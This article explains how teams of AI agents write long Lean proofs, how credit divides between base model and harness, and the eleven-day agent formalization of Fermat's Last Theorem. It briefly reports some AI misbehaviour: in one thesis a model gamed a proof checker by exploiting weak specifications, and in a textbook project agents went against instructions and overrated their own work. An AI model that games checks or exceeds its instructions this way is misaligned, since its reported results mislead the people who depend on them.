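# AI agent teams and long formal proofs: how much comes from the model and how much from the harness

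## Formal proof, language-model agents and the harness around them

Formalization means rewriting mathematics in a programming language so strict that a computer can check every step of a proof. For years people did this slowly, by hand. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a formal proof of a theorem by the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, took roughly eighteen months of sustained community effort, according to *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026). Since 2025, teams of language-model agents have taken over much of the writing. They have formalized research papers, whole textbooks and, in August 2026, a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

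In each of these projects a language model ran inside a harness, ordinary software that gave it tasks, ran the proof checker, stored finished lemmas and combined the work of many copies of the model. In some of them people also supplied the plan. How much of the result comes from the model and how much from the harness matters to anyone who wants to repeat it. If it comes mostly from the harness, a group with good software can repeat it with a modest model, but if it comes mostly from the model, the next model may make elaborate software unnecessary.

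### Lean, its kernel and its library

Most of these projects use Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant, meaning a program that checks formal proofs. Here is a complete theorem with its proof, from Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the language's manual:

```
theorem excluded_middle (P : Prop) : P ∨ ¬ P := Classical.em P
```

Read aloud, the line goes: "Theorem excluded_middle. Let P be any proposition. Then P holds or P does not hold. Proof: apply the known fact Classical.em to P." The statement comes before `:=` and the proof comes after it. This proof only cites an earlier result. Other proofs consist of tactics, which are commands that construct the argument. In `example : 2 + 2 ≠ 5 := by decide`, the tactic `decide` proves the statement by calculation.

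However a proof is written, Lean turns it into a proof term, a fully explicit record of the argument. A core program called the kernel, which Lean's developers deliberately kept small, checks whether the term proves the stated theorem. Because every tactic's output has to pass this check, a bug in a tactic can't cause Lean to accept a false theorem. The check also makes Lean suitable for machine-written mathematics, since a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust the proof's author.

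A Lean proof can compile and still fail to establish its theorem if it depends on a false axiom or on `sorry`. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so no theorem that depends on a false one can be trusted. With an axiom that asserts a falsehood, a proof that 2 = 5 takes one line. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms. `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. It uses a special axiom that can prove anything, so it is useful in a draft but does not count as proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used by the lemmas it cites, and so exposes a forgotten `sorry` in any of them. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks for unreviewed AI-generated proofs, which it groups with deliberately misleading ones.

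The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the intended one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This statement compiles in Lean, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it could compile, whereas a mistake that left the statement true but weaker than intended would be harder to notice. A formal statement is faithful if it expresses the original claim at full strength.

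Formal proofs build on libraries, above all Mathlib, which more than 600 contributors have written since 2017. Mathlib has about two million lines of code. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the library covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate mathematics and selected research topics.

### Why length is its own difficulty

Research papers omit steps that an expert can fill in, and they cite decades of earlier work. A Lean proof can't skip any steps, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that only a tiny fraction of mathematics has been formalized so that a new proof could cite it.

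The first obstacle is often a missing definition. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) points out that most results by AI systems concern mathematics that Mathlib already represents well, and elsewhere an agent has to develop the theory from the ground up. That can be a large job before any proving starts. Buzzard describes an example in which it took more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

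Another difficulty is the number of parts. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* counts 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas in the Fermat proof. Even a single research paper may need hundreds of definitions and lemmas that depend on one another. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *LeanMarathon* that such projects fail the way large software projects do, because a change to one definition breaks distant proofs, or because a lemma is stated slightly wrong and the work built on it, though correct, proves the wrong thing. These problems don't arise for a prover that handles isolated theorems one at a time.

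Compilation gets slower too. When a file changes, Lean recompiles every file that depends on it, even if the change is only inside a proof. The largest projects also need powerful hardware. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat code on his own machine, and succeeded only on one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The last difficulty is the models' own limits. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long session fills it. One substantial theorem may need tens of thousands of lines of Lean. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a system aimed at the classification of finite simple groups, treats this as more than a current agent can reliably finish in one uninterrupted run. Zhang and colleagues add that a lone agent tends to patch one part of a proof at the expense of another, overrate its own output, and fail to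 recover once its work has drifted from the target. They built their harness to contain these faults, so the diagnosis supports their own design, but other groups report similar problems.

### Base model, agent and harness

The base model is the trained language model without any software around it. It takes in text and produces text, so it can write Lean code but cannot compile that code or open a file.

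The harness is everything that surrounds the model at run time: the prompts, the tools, the loop that runs the checker, task scheduling, memory and shared libraries. Some authors call it a "scaffold". An agent is one running copy of the model that uses tools and works on a task over many steps. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* gives the developers' shorthand as "Agent = Model + Harness". Many formalization projects start from a general-purpose coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, and add Lean tools.

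It follows that a test of an agent is always a test of both, a point that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes explicitly. (The same guide uses "evaluation harness" for something else, the software that runs a test and grades the answers.)

### The parts of a harness

The innermost part of the harness is a loop in which the model writes some Lean, the harness compiles it, and any error messages go back to the model for another try. Language models often write Lean that looks plausible but is wrong in a detail that the compiler catches at once. Having the compiler check the work instead of the model also helps with the overconfidence that Zhang and colleagues describe. An agent repeats this loop many times, so speed matters. Lea, the system that Patel, Arturi and colleagues describe in *Lea* (2026), keeps a Lean process running between checks to avoid restarting it each time.

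Agents need to search Mathlib because its two million lines do not fit in a context window and models do not reliably recall exact lemma names from training. Without search, an agent may spend hours proving what already exists. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave their agents several tools for searching Mathlib by file, text and declaration. They also made every tool cut off long output, since a single careless search could otherwise fill the context window.

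Decomposition turns a proof too long for one run into lemmas that are short enough. A theorem of Hao Huang, which settled the Sensitivity Conjecture, shows how this works. Take the n-dimensional hypercube, whose corners are the strings of n bits, with an edge between any two strings that differ in one place. Huang's theorem is that among any 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners, one more than half, some corner has at least √n neighbours in the chosen set. On Prove2Me, the collaborative platform that Chen and colleagues built, the proof splits into three main lemmas:

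1. If a symmetric matrix has entries −1, 0 and 1, and a zero wherever two corners are not neighbours, its largest eigenvalue is at most the largest number of neighbours of any corner.
2. (Cauchy's interlace theorem.) If an N × N symmetric matrix has eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and one keeps only m of its rows and the matching columns, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is at least λ₁₊ₙ₋ₘ, with N in place of the subscript n.
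3. A certain matrix of this kind for the whole hypercube has eigenvalues √n and −√n, each occurring 2ⁿ⁻¹ times.

Now let N = 2ⁿ and m = 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1. The eigenvalue in the second lemma is then the 2ⁿ⁻¹-th largest, which is √n by the third lemma. The first lemma then gives √n neighbours. A short Lean file, which Chen and colleagues call a proof-sketch, can carry out this derivation before the three lemmas are proved. Once Lean accepts the file, three agents can each work on one lemma without opening the main theorem, and proving all three lemmas completes the theorem's proof.

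A plan of this type for a whole project is called a blueprint. It lists small statements and records which ones each proof uses. These links form a dependency graph, in which each statement points to those it relies on. The graph contains no cycles, because a lemma must not help to prove itself. Mathematicians wrote blueprints for human teams before these agents existed. In some AI projects people still write them and in others the model does, which greatly affects what can be concluded about the model from the result. A first plan is rarely right, so *FormaTheoria* alternates between two agents, one that tries to prove a lemma and one that splits it further when the first gets stuck. The graph is kept between runs and serves as the memory that the model lacks.

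A harness with a dependency graph can schedule work mostly by tracking which lemmas are complete. In Lea, a lemma becomes ready once everything it depends on is complete, and LeanMarathon assigns ready lemmas to several agents in parallel. The harness of Gloeckle and colleagues did not track dependencies in this way. It returned blocked tasks to the queue unchanged, and 4,668 of the 29,691 agent runs whose outcomes they classified ended with the agent reporting that it could not proceed. Agents also went against instructions by trying to prove theorems that the textbook only cited, so the harness included agents to compare progress with the list of targets.

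A shared library addresses a different weakness, which is that agents don't know what other agents have done. In the same textbook project, agents working on different chapters defined one data type three times, and the duplicates were hard to merge. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) mentions duplicated work as one reason early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed. Prove2Me permanently stores each statement with a description in ordinary language and instructs agents to search those descriptions before they add anything new.

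The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the intended mathematics, so statements need a separate review. An error near the top of the graph wastes all the work beneath it, so LeanMarathon assigns an agent to compare the official, blueprint and Lean versions of each target theorem before large-scale proving begins. That agent may report a mismatch but may not edit anything. On Prove2Me, an agent that has seen only the Lean code translates it back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the source. Hiding the source from the agent is sensible because an agent that knew the intended meaning might read the code too charitably. *Numina Fuse* (2026), another multi-agent system, added statement checks after people had found three faulty statements in one project, including a theorem with a hypothesis that nothing could satisfy.

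Finally, the harness has to merge the agents' work without letting one agent's repair break another's proof. Gloeckle and colleagues followed the routine of human programming teams. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, and a change entered the main version only if two reviewing agents approved it and the whole project still compiled. Changes waited in a single queue, which became a bottleneck when many agents were active, because a change could be out of date by the time its turn came. Prove2Me largely avoids the queue by keeping statements and proofs in separate files, so a new proof doesn't change anything that other work depends on.

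As models improve, they will probably need some of these parts less than others. A model with a longer memory and better judgement might need less help with decomposition or review. But any large team of agents will presumably still need merging, however capable each agent becomes, since human programmers need it too.

### Training on a checker's feedback

A proof checker can also improve a model before it is used. Tan's master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), distinguishes using the checker in training from using it at run time. In training, the model attempts many proofs, the checker marks each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way. At run time the weights stay fixed, and the harness uses the checker's verdicts to decide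 what to try next. It might generate thousands of candidates and keep the first that compiles, or break a goal into smaller ones.

Tan tried both training the model and improving the harness, on proofs that software meets its specification. Training raised the share of tasks solved in the language Dafny from 9.7% to 31.1%. In Lean, with the base model fixed, a harness with decomposition and a proof reviser solved 69.2% of a pilot set, compared with 46.2% for simple error repair. We can't tell from these gains which method is stronger, because the languages and tasks differ. An earlier training run had seemed far more successful, climbing from 2.2% to 58.1%, until Tan found that the model had been exploiting weak specifications. A checker accepts any valid proof of the formal statement, even when the statement is too weak, so training on its verdict rewards those proofs too.

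The two uses are distinct in principle but hard to separate in commercial products. Hugging Face explains that a harness can also run during training and feed its results back into the model, and that companies design products such as Claude Code to work with the models inside them. A base model may therefore already be trained to edit files and read compiler errors. The usual convention, which is reasonable, is to credit the model with anything it learned in training.

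### From 25,000 lines to 13 million

The formal proofs have grown very quickly in length. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* gives the sizes of three developments by the company's system, Gauss: 3,500 lines in June 2025, 25,000 in September 2025 for a strong form of the prime number theorem, and about 200,000 in February 2026 for sphere packing, a project that human mathematicians had begun. The Fermat proof of August 2026 came to about 13 million lines, about 500 times as long as the September 2025 proof.

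Line counts are a rough measure. The sphere-packing code had reached 500,000 lines before Gauss condensed it, and about 2.5 million lines of the Fermat proof are generated boilerplate. But growth this large would show up under any measure.

The cause is much less clear. Over the same months the base models improved, the harnesses became more elaborate, and the amount of human planning varied from project to project. Chen and colleagues faced this problem when they compared four projects on Prove2Me with the textbook of Gloeckle and colleagues. The Prove2Me projects used far fewer agents. Chen and colleagues gave two possible explanations, a newer generation of models and a harness designed for teams of provers, but their data could not separate them. Doing so would require runs that hold the model fixed and vary only the harness, which they left to future work.

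## What it means to divide a result between model and harness

Chen and colleagues left to future work a comparison that keeps the model fixed and changes only the harness. This would show how much a harness adds to one model. Testing whether it adds as much to another model requires at least four runs on the same task, with an older and a newer model each run in a simple harness and in an elaborate one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, call this two-by-two grid the minimal valid design.

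### The two-by-two table

Let S(m, h) stand for the success of model m in harness h, for example the share of a set of theorems that it proves. Suppose that four runs gave these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Simple harness | Elaborate harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 35% |
| New model | 40% | 75% |

The model effect is what a change of model adds while the harness stays fixed. Here it is 20 points in the simple harness and 40 in the elaborate one. The harness effect is what a change of harness adds while the model stays fixed, which is 15 points for the old model and 35 for the new one. The interaction is the difference between those two harness effects:

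[S(new, elaborate) − S(new, simple)] − [S(old, elaborate) − S(old, simple)] = 35 − 15 = 20 points

The difference between the two model effects gives the same number. If the interaction were zero, the harness would add the same amount to either model, and nobody would need a rule for dividing the gain. A positive interaction means that the elaborate harness helps the new model more than it helped the old one. It can also be negative, when the harness does a job that the new model can now do without help.

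Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three closely ranked models in each of three harnesses on 100 software tasks. In the most basic harness, GPT-5.4 solved 55% and GLM-5.1 solved 52.5%. In the fullest one, GLM-5.1 led by 65.5% to 63.5%. The change of harness added 13 points to GLM-5.1's score and 8.5 to GPT-5.4's, which reversed their order. Each figure averages only two runs, though, so a lead of two or three points could be noise. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a similar study of medical tasks, reports the variation between repeated runs separately for this reason.

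### The averaged split

In the invented table, replacing both parts raises success from 20% to 75%, a gain of 55 points. The model's part in that gain depends on the order of the upgrades. If the new model comes first, it brings 20 points and the harness brings the other 35. If the harness comes first, it brings 15 and the model 40. Neither order has a better claim than the other, so one can average them:

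model's share = ½ [S(new, simple) − S(old, simple)] + ½ [S(new, elaborate) − S(old, elaborate)] = ½ (20 + 40) = 30 points

The same average for the harness is ½ (15 + 35) = 25 points, and the two shares add up to 55. This average is the Shapley value from game theory. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, credits each player with the average amount they add to those already there when players join in a random order. This is the only rule that satisfies a few simple conditions, including that the credits add up to the total and that players in identical positions get equal credit.

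The rule in effect assigns half of the interaction to the model and half to the harness, which is only a convention. *MedicalHarness*, for instance, counts all of it in its "harness share".

Some long proofs may be an extreme case, where the project fails with three of the four combinations of model and harness and succeeds only with the new model in the elaborate harness. Whichever part is added second then gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each part half. In Shapley's example, one person owns a left glove and another owns a right glove. A pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing, so each owner gets fifty cents. The equal split means only that the project needed both parts. It would be the same if the harness had taken a weekend to write and the model a year to train.

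Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, go further, arguing that there is no reasonable way to allocate portions in such cases. They describe fowl that develop yellow shanks only if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will conclude that the trait is genetic, while a farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain and varies the feed will attribute it to the feed. Similarly, a laboratory that tries many models in one harness can credit the model, while a laboratory that tries many harnesses around one strong model can credit the harness.

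The split also depends on what counts as an input. If the project also needed a human plan, the model, the harness and the plan would each get a third, even though the model did the same work. If either of two harnesses would have been enough and the calculation included both, the model would get two thirds and each harness a sixth.

The losses measured by ablations can add up to more than the total gain. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) defines a component's contribution as the full system's score minus the score without that component. In the invented table, going back to the simple harness lowers the 75% score by 35 points, and going back to the old model lowers it by 40. These losses total 75 points, more than the 55 gained by changing both, because each includes the whole interaction. Rothman and Greenland give a medical example with hypothetical cancer rates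 of 12 per 100,000 among people who both smoke and drink, 3 among those who only drink, and 4 among those who only smoke. One can then attribute 75% of the first group's cases to smoking and 67% to drinking. Both figures are correct, but they overlap, so they aren't shares of one total, and the same is true of the losses in a table of ablations.

### Shares of variation

Studies that test many models and harnesses often report how much of the variation in scores is associated with each factor. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006), a paper on genes and environment, accepts that one factor may account for more of the variation across a population even where it makes no sense to credit either in a single case. It also argues that analysis of variance, the usual statistical technique, measures this badly. Each factor's share depends on which models and harnesses are in the sample.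 *Diversity and its causes* recounts how the geneticist Richard Lewontin objected to estimates of heritability for the same reason.

Sampling can greatly affect the result. On software and similar tasks, two studies of agents reached opposite findings, which can both be correct for their own samples. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked models of nearly equal strength and found 7.8 times as much variance between harnesses as between models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which compares systems across many benchmarks, found a spread between models 5.2 times the spread between harnesses.

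The split is also less reliable when most models have run in only one harness. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues, and attributed 53% of the variation in ability to the model, 38% to the harness and 9% to the particular pair. But 93 of the 111 models had run in only one harness, so for most runs the statistical assumptions determined the split. Among the 35 runs that crossed models with harnesses, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%, with wide margins of error.

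### Retries in a proof of 100 lemmas

A long proof succeeds only if all its parts do. Suppose a proof has 100 lemmas, the model proves each one on a single attempt with probability p, and attempts are independent. With one try per lemma, the whole proof succeeds with probability p¹⁰⁰, which is about 3 in 100,000 when p is 90%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same exponential decline for any chain of steps.

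Now let the harness check every attempt with Lean and allow up to k tries per lemma. A lemma stays unproved only if all k tries fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The whole proof therefore succeeds with probability

[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]¹⁰⁰

The part in brackets is the standard formula for repeated attempts with a perfect checker, as in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026). With p = 90% and five tries, a lemma fails once in 100,000 cases and the proof succeeds 99.9% of the time. A model with a success rate of 1% fares very differently:

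| Tries allowed per lemma | Whole proof, 1% per attempt | Whole proof, 90% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | 0.003% |
| 5 | practically 0 | 99.9% |
| 500 | 52% | practically 100% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | practically 100% |

With five tries per lemma, the weak model has only a 4.9% chance of proving each one, so it would almost never finish a 100-lemma proof. With 500 tries, its chance rises to 99.3% per lemma, and it finishes the whole proof about half the time. A checking loop can therefore make a weak model reliable on individual lemmas, but it takes many more attempts. If attempts on each lemma stop at the first success, the strong model uses about 111 attempts for the whole proof, while the weak model, limited to 500 per lemma, uses about 9,900.

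Any two rows of the table form a two-by-two grid, with the number of tries as the harness. Going from one try to five, the averaged split is even, because neither the better model nor the extra tries achieve anything alone. Going from one try to 500, the model's share drops to 24 points and the harness's rises to 76. At 1,000 tries, the harness's share is almost the whole result. The two models are the same throughout, so a split measured with one pair of harnesses may not hold for another.

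The weak model's success depends on Lean checking its proofs, because one correct proof among 500 attempts is enough if a checker can recognise it. A harness without a checker can let agents vote, but voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Their 20-disk version takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent chose a single move, and the harness accepted a move once it was three votes ahead. The run finished without an error.

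Short steps also save money. Suppose a proof has two halves, and a model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. If it must get both right in one attempt, it succeeds 1% of the time and needs 100 attempts on average. If Lean checks the halves separately, each half takes about ten attempts, and each attempt is shorter. Meyerson and colleagues derive a general version of this result for their voting scheme, in which the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps given to each agent.

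### When failures are correlated

Assuming independence is optimistic. If 90% is only an average, and the model always proves 90 of the lemmas but never the other ten, no number of retries would finish the project. Retries also can't prove a lemma that is false because someone stated it wrongly.

Most real cases lie between this and independence. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that if enough problems have success rates close to zero, the benefit of more attempts across the whole set follows a slow power law, even though the chance of solving each problem improves exponentially. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), a model trained to write Lean proofs, solved 59 problems from PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, with 64 attempts at each. With 2,048 attempts at each, 32 times as many, it solved 93.

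A harness can cause a model to repeat its failures. The loop described earlier returns an error message to the model, usually along with the failed proof. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, tested the parts of such prompts separately with the model Qwen3.6-27B on 167 hard competition problems, with four attempts at each. The model solved 45 problems when they simply asked for a correct proof, but only 18 when they showed it a failed proof, which it often copied word for word. When they added the compiler's error message to the failed proof, it solved 40. A failed proof of some other theorem did little harm, so the harm came from seeing its own failure. Qwen ran without its reasoning mode, and the second model in the study was even smaller, so the strongest current agents may well handle their own failures better.

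If failures are correlated, repeating the same kind of try helps little, and the harness has to change something between tries, such as by splitting the lemma, starting afresh or giving the task to a different model. Meyerson and colleagues found more steps with two wrong votes in a row than they would expect if errors were independent, and they reduced the number of such steps by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted.

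### Confounders to look for

A confounder is anything else that differs between two runs and could explain their different results. At least seven confounders could affect comparisons between reported AI formalization runs.

The token budget is probably the most common confounding factor. An elaborate harness usually uses more tokens, and a simple harness given the same number might do as well. Comparing harnesses at equal numbers of attempts doesn't solve this, because attempts can differ greatly in size. In Li and Li's longer runs, a repair attempt included its history and averaged about 9,100 input tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. Even the label "pass@32" is ambiguous. It usually means 32 independent attempts, but for the Lean solver in *CAM-Bench* (2026) it means 32 successive repair turns.

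Human planning is easy to overlook because it happens before the run starts. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately put the strategy for the puzzle into every prompt to test execution separately from insight. A formalization project that starts from a human blueprint also mainly tests execution, intentionally or not.

Existing formal libraries give some projects a head start, and since libraries grow, a newer model often has more to build on. Library changes can also cause failures, and every method failed on thirty of Li and Li's problems because they use a notation that the version of Mathlib used there no longer accepts. Public Lean proofs also help if they are in the training data, and a model keeps what it learned from a library even when the library is removed at run time. Tan mentions that the training of Goedel-Prover, an open-source prover, began with every verified proof in Mathlib.

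When a company trains a model inside its own harness, it creates an interaction between the two, and the model may lose what it gained from this training when it is moved to another harness. Tuning a harness by hand to one model can have the same effect. In Bulut's data, a harness from the company EPAM solved 53% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 26% with GPT-4o, which reached 38% to 39% in two other harnesses.

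Unreported failures make a lucky run look like a dependable method. If each run has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 67%. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) lists three submissions of one model in that EPAM harness, which solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks out of 500. The harness may have changed between submissions, but a reader who saw only the last would get too favorable an impression.

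The size of an improvement depends on the baseline. In Li and Li's experiment, adding the error message to a prompt with the failed proof raised the number of problems solved from 18 to 40, but this was no better than fresh attempts, which solved 45. A baseline harness can also hide differences between models. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), models of different ability tie when the harness takes every critical step itself.

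### Which design removes which confounder

| Confounder | Design that removes it |
|---|---|
| Token budget | The same cap on total tokens or money in every cell |
| Human planning | The same plan in every cell, or none; runs with and without it measure its effect |
| Existing libraries | One frozen version of Lean and Mathlib, with no other code available |
| Public proofs in the training data | Theorems with no public formal proof before the models' training ended |
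| Training inside the harness | Every model also runs in harnesses from other developers |
| Unreported failures | A number of runs announced in advance, with all of them reported |
| Choice of baseline | Several baselines, including fresh attempts at equal cost |

An experiment that changes only the harness keeps the model's training constant, but its result holds for that model, and another might gain more or less. Changing only the model gives a fair ranking within one harness, but doesn't separate general ability from memorised proofs or practice in that harness. Testing every model with every harness also measures how the two interact. Zhang, Xu and colleagues would also keep the order of tasks, the grading script and the stopping rules constant. Even a large leaderboard can't replace these experiments, because teams choose their models and harnesses together, so Bulut treats none of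 the effects in those data as causal.

A single observed run fills one cell of the table. It proves that this model can succeed in this harness, but analyzing the run can't fill in the other three cells. An audit of the finished code checks whether the result counts as a success, for instance whether the formal statements are faithful.

Running all four cells repeatedly on a proof the size of Fermat's Last Theorem would be extremely expensive, so controlled experiments have to use smaller tasks. Their results may not carry over to long proofs. A system that proves 99% of lemmas and one that proves 99.9% would look almost the same in a small test, but the first would prove all of 100 independent lemmas 37% of the time and the second 90%.

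## A single large run observed: Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Between 7 and 17 August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic, which develops Claude, announced the proof on 4 September and called it the largest ever constructed in Lean. Dozens of agents worked in parallel and generated about six billion output tokens. They ran on an internal, general-purpose model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

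Kevin Buzzard has led a human project on the same theorem since 2024, with a grant of £1 million over five years. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he says he promised only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s. The agents also proved those results.

A single run fills only one cell of the two-by-two table, here a strong model in an elaborate harness. This run is more informative than most because Anthropic had already tried to prove the theorem several times without Prove2Me, the platform Chen and colleagues built, and failed.

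### The proof the agents followed

The agents did not look for a new proof. According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, they followed the argument that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published in 1995, as Darmon, Diamond and Taylor set it out in a long exposition. It is a proof by contradiction. If aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for a large prime p, then the curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), known as a Frey curve, would have properties that no curve can have. The argument has three main parts:

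1. A theorem of Barry Mazur concerns a representation attached to the curve, which describes how the symmetries of algebraic numbers rearrange some of the curve's points. Mazur's theorem shows that this representation is irreducible, meaning that it does not break into smaller pieces.
2. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, meaning that its arithmetic matches that of a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry. This part starts from the Langlands–Tunnell theorem at the prime 3, switches to the prime 5 where necessary, and relies on a step called modularity lifting.
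3. Kenneth Ribet's "level lowering" shows that the representation would then also come from a modular form of level 2. No suitable form of that level exists, so the supposed solution can't exist either.

Buzzard points out that the agents' version of this argument works only for primes from 17 upwards. The smaller odd primes all belong to a class called regular primes, and a human team had already formalized the theorem for that class. (The smallest prime outside it is 37.)

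The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects, Buzzard's and the one on regular primes. Those files are a tiny share of the more than 60,000 in the finished proof, but some were important. In an assessment that Anthropic published with the timeline, Claude lists the machinery for modularity lifting among the parts the agents partly adapted from Buzzard's project.

Human planning entered the run in the same way, through published work. The outline came from the literature, and the opening reduction came from Buzzard's blueprint. The agents then had to turn the rest of the outline into thousands of Lean statements, some about objects that Mathlib did not yet define, such as the Jacobians of modular curves. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compared selected parts of the code with the original papers and found that the code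 follows the classical strategy, though it specializes some intermediate results to Frey curves.

### How Prove2Me works

Prove2Me stores the statement of each theorem separately from its proof, on a page called a theorem card. Chen and colleagues illustrate the design with the Sensitivity Conjecture, whose proof uses three main lemmas. The card for the first lemma, which bounds the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, is named `max_degree_ge_lambda_max`. It contains a description in ordinary language, a list of the files the statement needs, and the statement in Lean, with `sorry` in place of a proof. It also fixes the versions of Lean and Mathlib so a later update can't break it.

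The platform accepts a card as soon as its statement compiles. Compiling shows only that the statement is well-formed Lean, so it may be false.

To prove the lemma, an agent submits a separate file with a theorem called `solution`. In Lean every object has a type. The number 2 has the type of natural numbers, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. The platform rejects the file if the type of `solution` differs from the type of the statement on the card, so a proof of something easier won't be accepted. It also rejects the file if it contains a `sorry` or a new axiom. An agent can instead disprove the lemma by submitting a `solution` whose type is the negation of the statement.

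A proof may import other cards, including cards that nobody has proved yet. In outline, such a proof-sketch looks like this:

```
-- Two cards, each a statement without a proof
theorem lemma_A : A := by sorry
theorem lemma_B : B := by sorry

-- A proof-sketch of T, in its own file, which imports both cards
theorem solution : T := combine lemma_A lemma_B
```

`A`, `B` and `T` stand for statements, and `combine` for an argument that derives `T` from `A` and `B`. The sketch contains no `sorry` of its own, so the platform accepts it and records that `T` depends on `A` and `B`. The real sketch for the Sensitivity Conjecture imports the three main lemmas and a small fourth one, which connects the matrix in the third lemma to the edges of the hypercube.

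Nobody can edit a statement or a sketch once the platform has accepted it. If agents could edit lemma A, a small change might break the sketch of T and every other proof that uses A. Because the statements never change, an accepted sketch permanently guarantees that T is true if A and B are. When agents have proved both, the platform automatically marks T as proved. T may be the last result that another theorem needs, so one new proof can lead the platform to mark a long chain of theorems as proved.

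Agents have to repair a false statement by adding a new card. In the Sensitivity Conjecture project, one agent posted a sketch that relied on a card called `gotsman_linial`. A second agent disproved that card, which lacked a condition for a boundary case. The first agent then posted `gotsman_linial_with_zero`, which included the condition, and this theorem completed that branch of the proof.

Other features help agents find and reuse each other's work. Agents can search the card descriptions, and the platform credits contributors when other proofs import a statement they proposed. The person in charge of a project can pick one official Lean version of each main lemma, because agents who formalize the same lemma in incompatible ways can't use each other's results. Agents also post progress and lessons in a discussion channel.

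In the Fermat run, this system split the proof into 29,511 cards. On average, a card's proof had about 350 lines, not counting generated boilerplate, and 18 small lemmas of its own. The run used about 200,000 output tokens per card, including those for planning and review. The search tool did not cover the small lemmas inside the proof files, which may help explain why the finished code contains so much duplication.

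### From the first card to the last

Anthropic's timeline records when the agents completed each major part:

| Date in August | Completed by the agents |
|---|---|
| 7 | Existence of the Taylor–Wiles primes, which modularity lifting needs |
| 8 | The switch between the primes 3 and 5; about 2,100 theorems in total |
| 11 | The case of Mazur's theorem that the proof needs |
| 12 | More than 10,000 theorems in total |
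| 14 | The central step of Ribet's level lowering |
| 17, 11:05 am | The case of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem that the proof needs |
| 17, 10:00 pm | The rest of level lowering, modularity lifting, and Fermat's Last Theorem |

The agents often greatly overestimated how long a part would take. On the morning of 11 August, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. On 16 August, an agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to finish a step that another agent had estimated at "weeks". The agent that finished it explained that a proof it had written two days earlier already contained most of the difficult part in another form.

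That step's proof was 7,300 lines long, and the platform accepted it on the first submission. Mathlib normally limits a file to 1,500 lines. Prove2Me can help an agent find results to import, but it doesn't help write the proof file itself. The ability to produce a correct file of this length comes mostly from the base model, and partly from ordinary coding tools that let the agent compile and correct its work.

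The agents also changed their plan as they went. On 13 August the number of proved theorems that the final theorem depended on fell because the agents had changed the dependency graph, but no work was lost. They proved about 30,300 theorems in total, and 97% of them are in the final proof.

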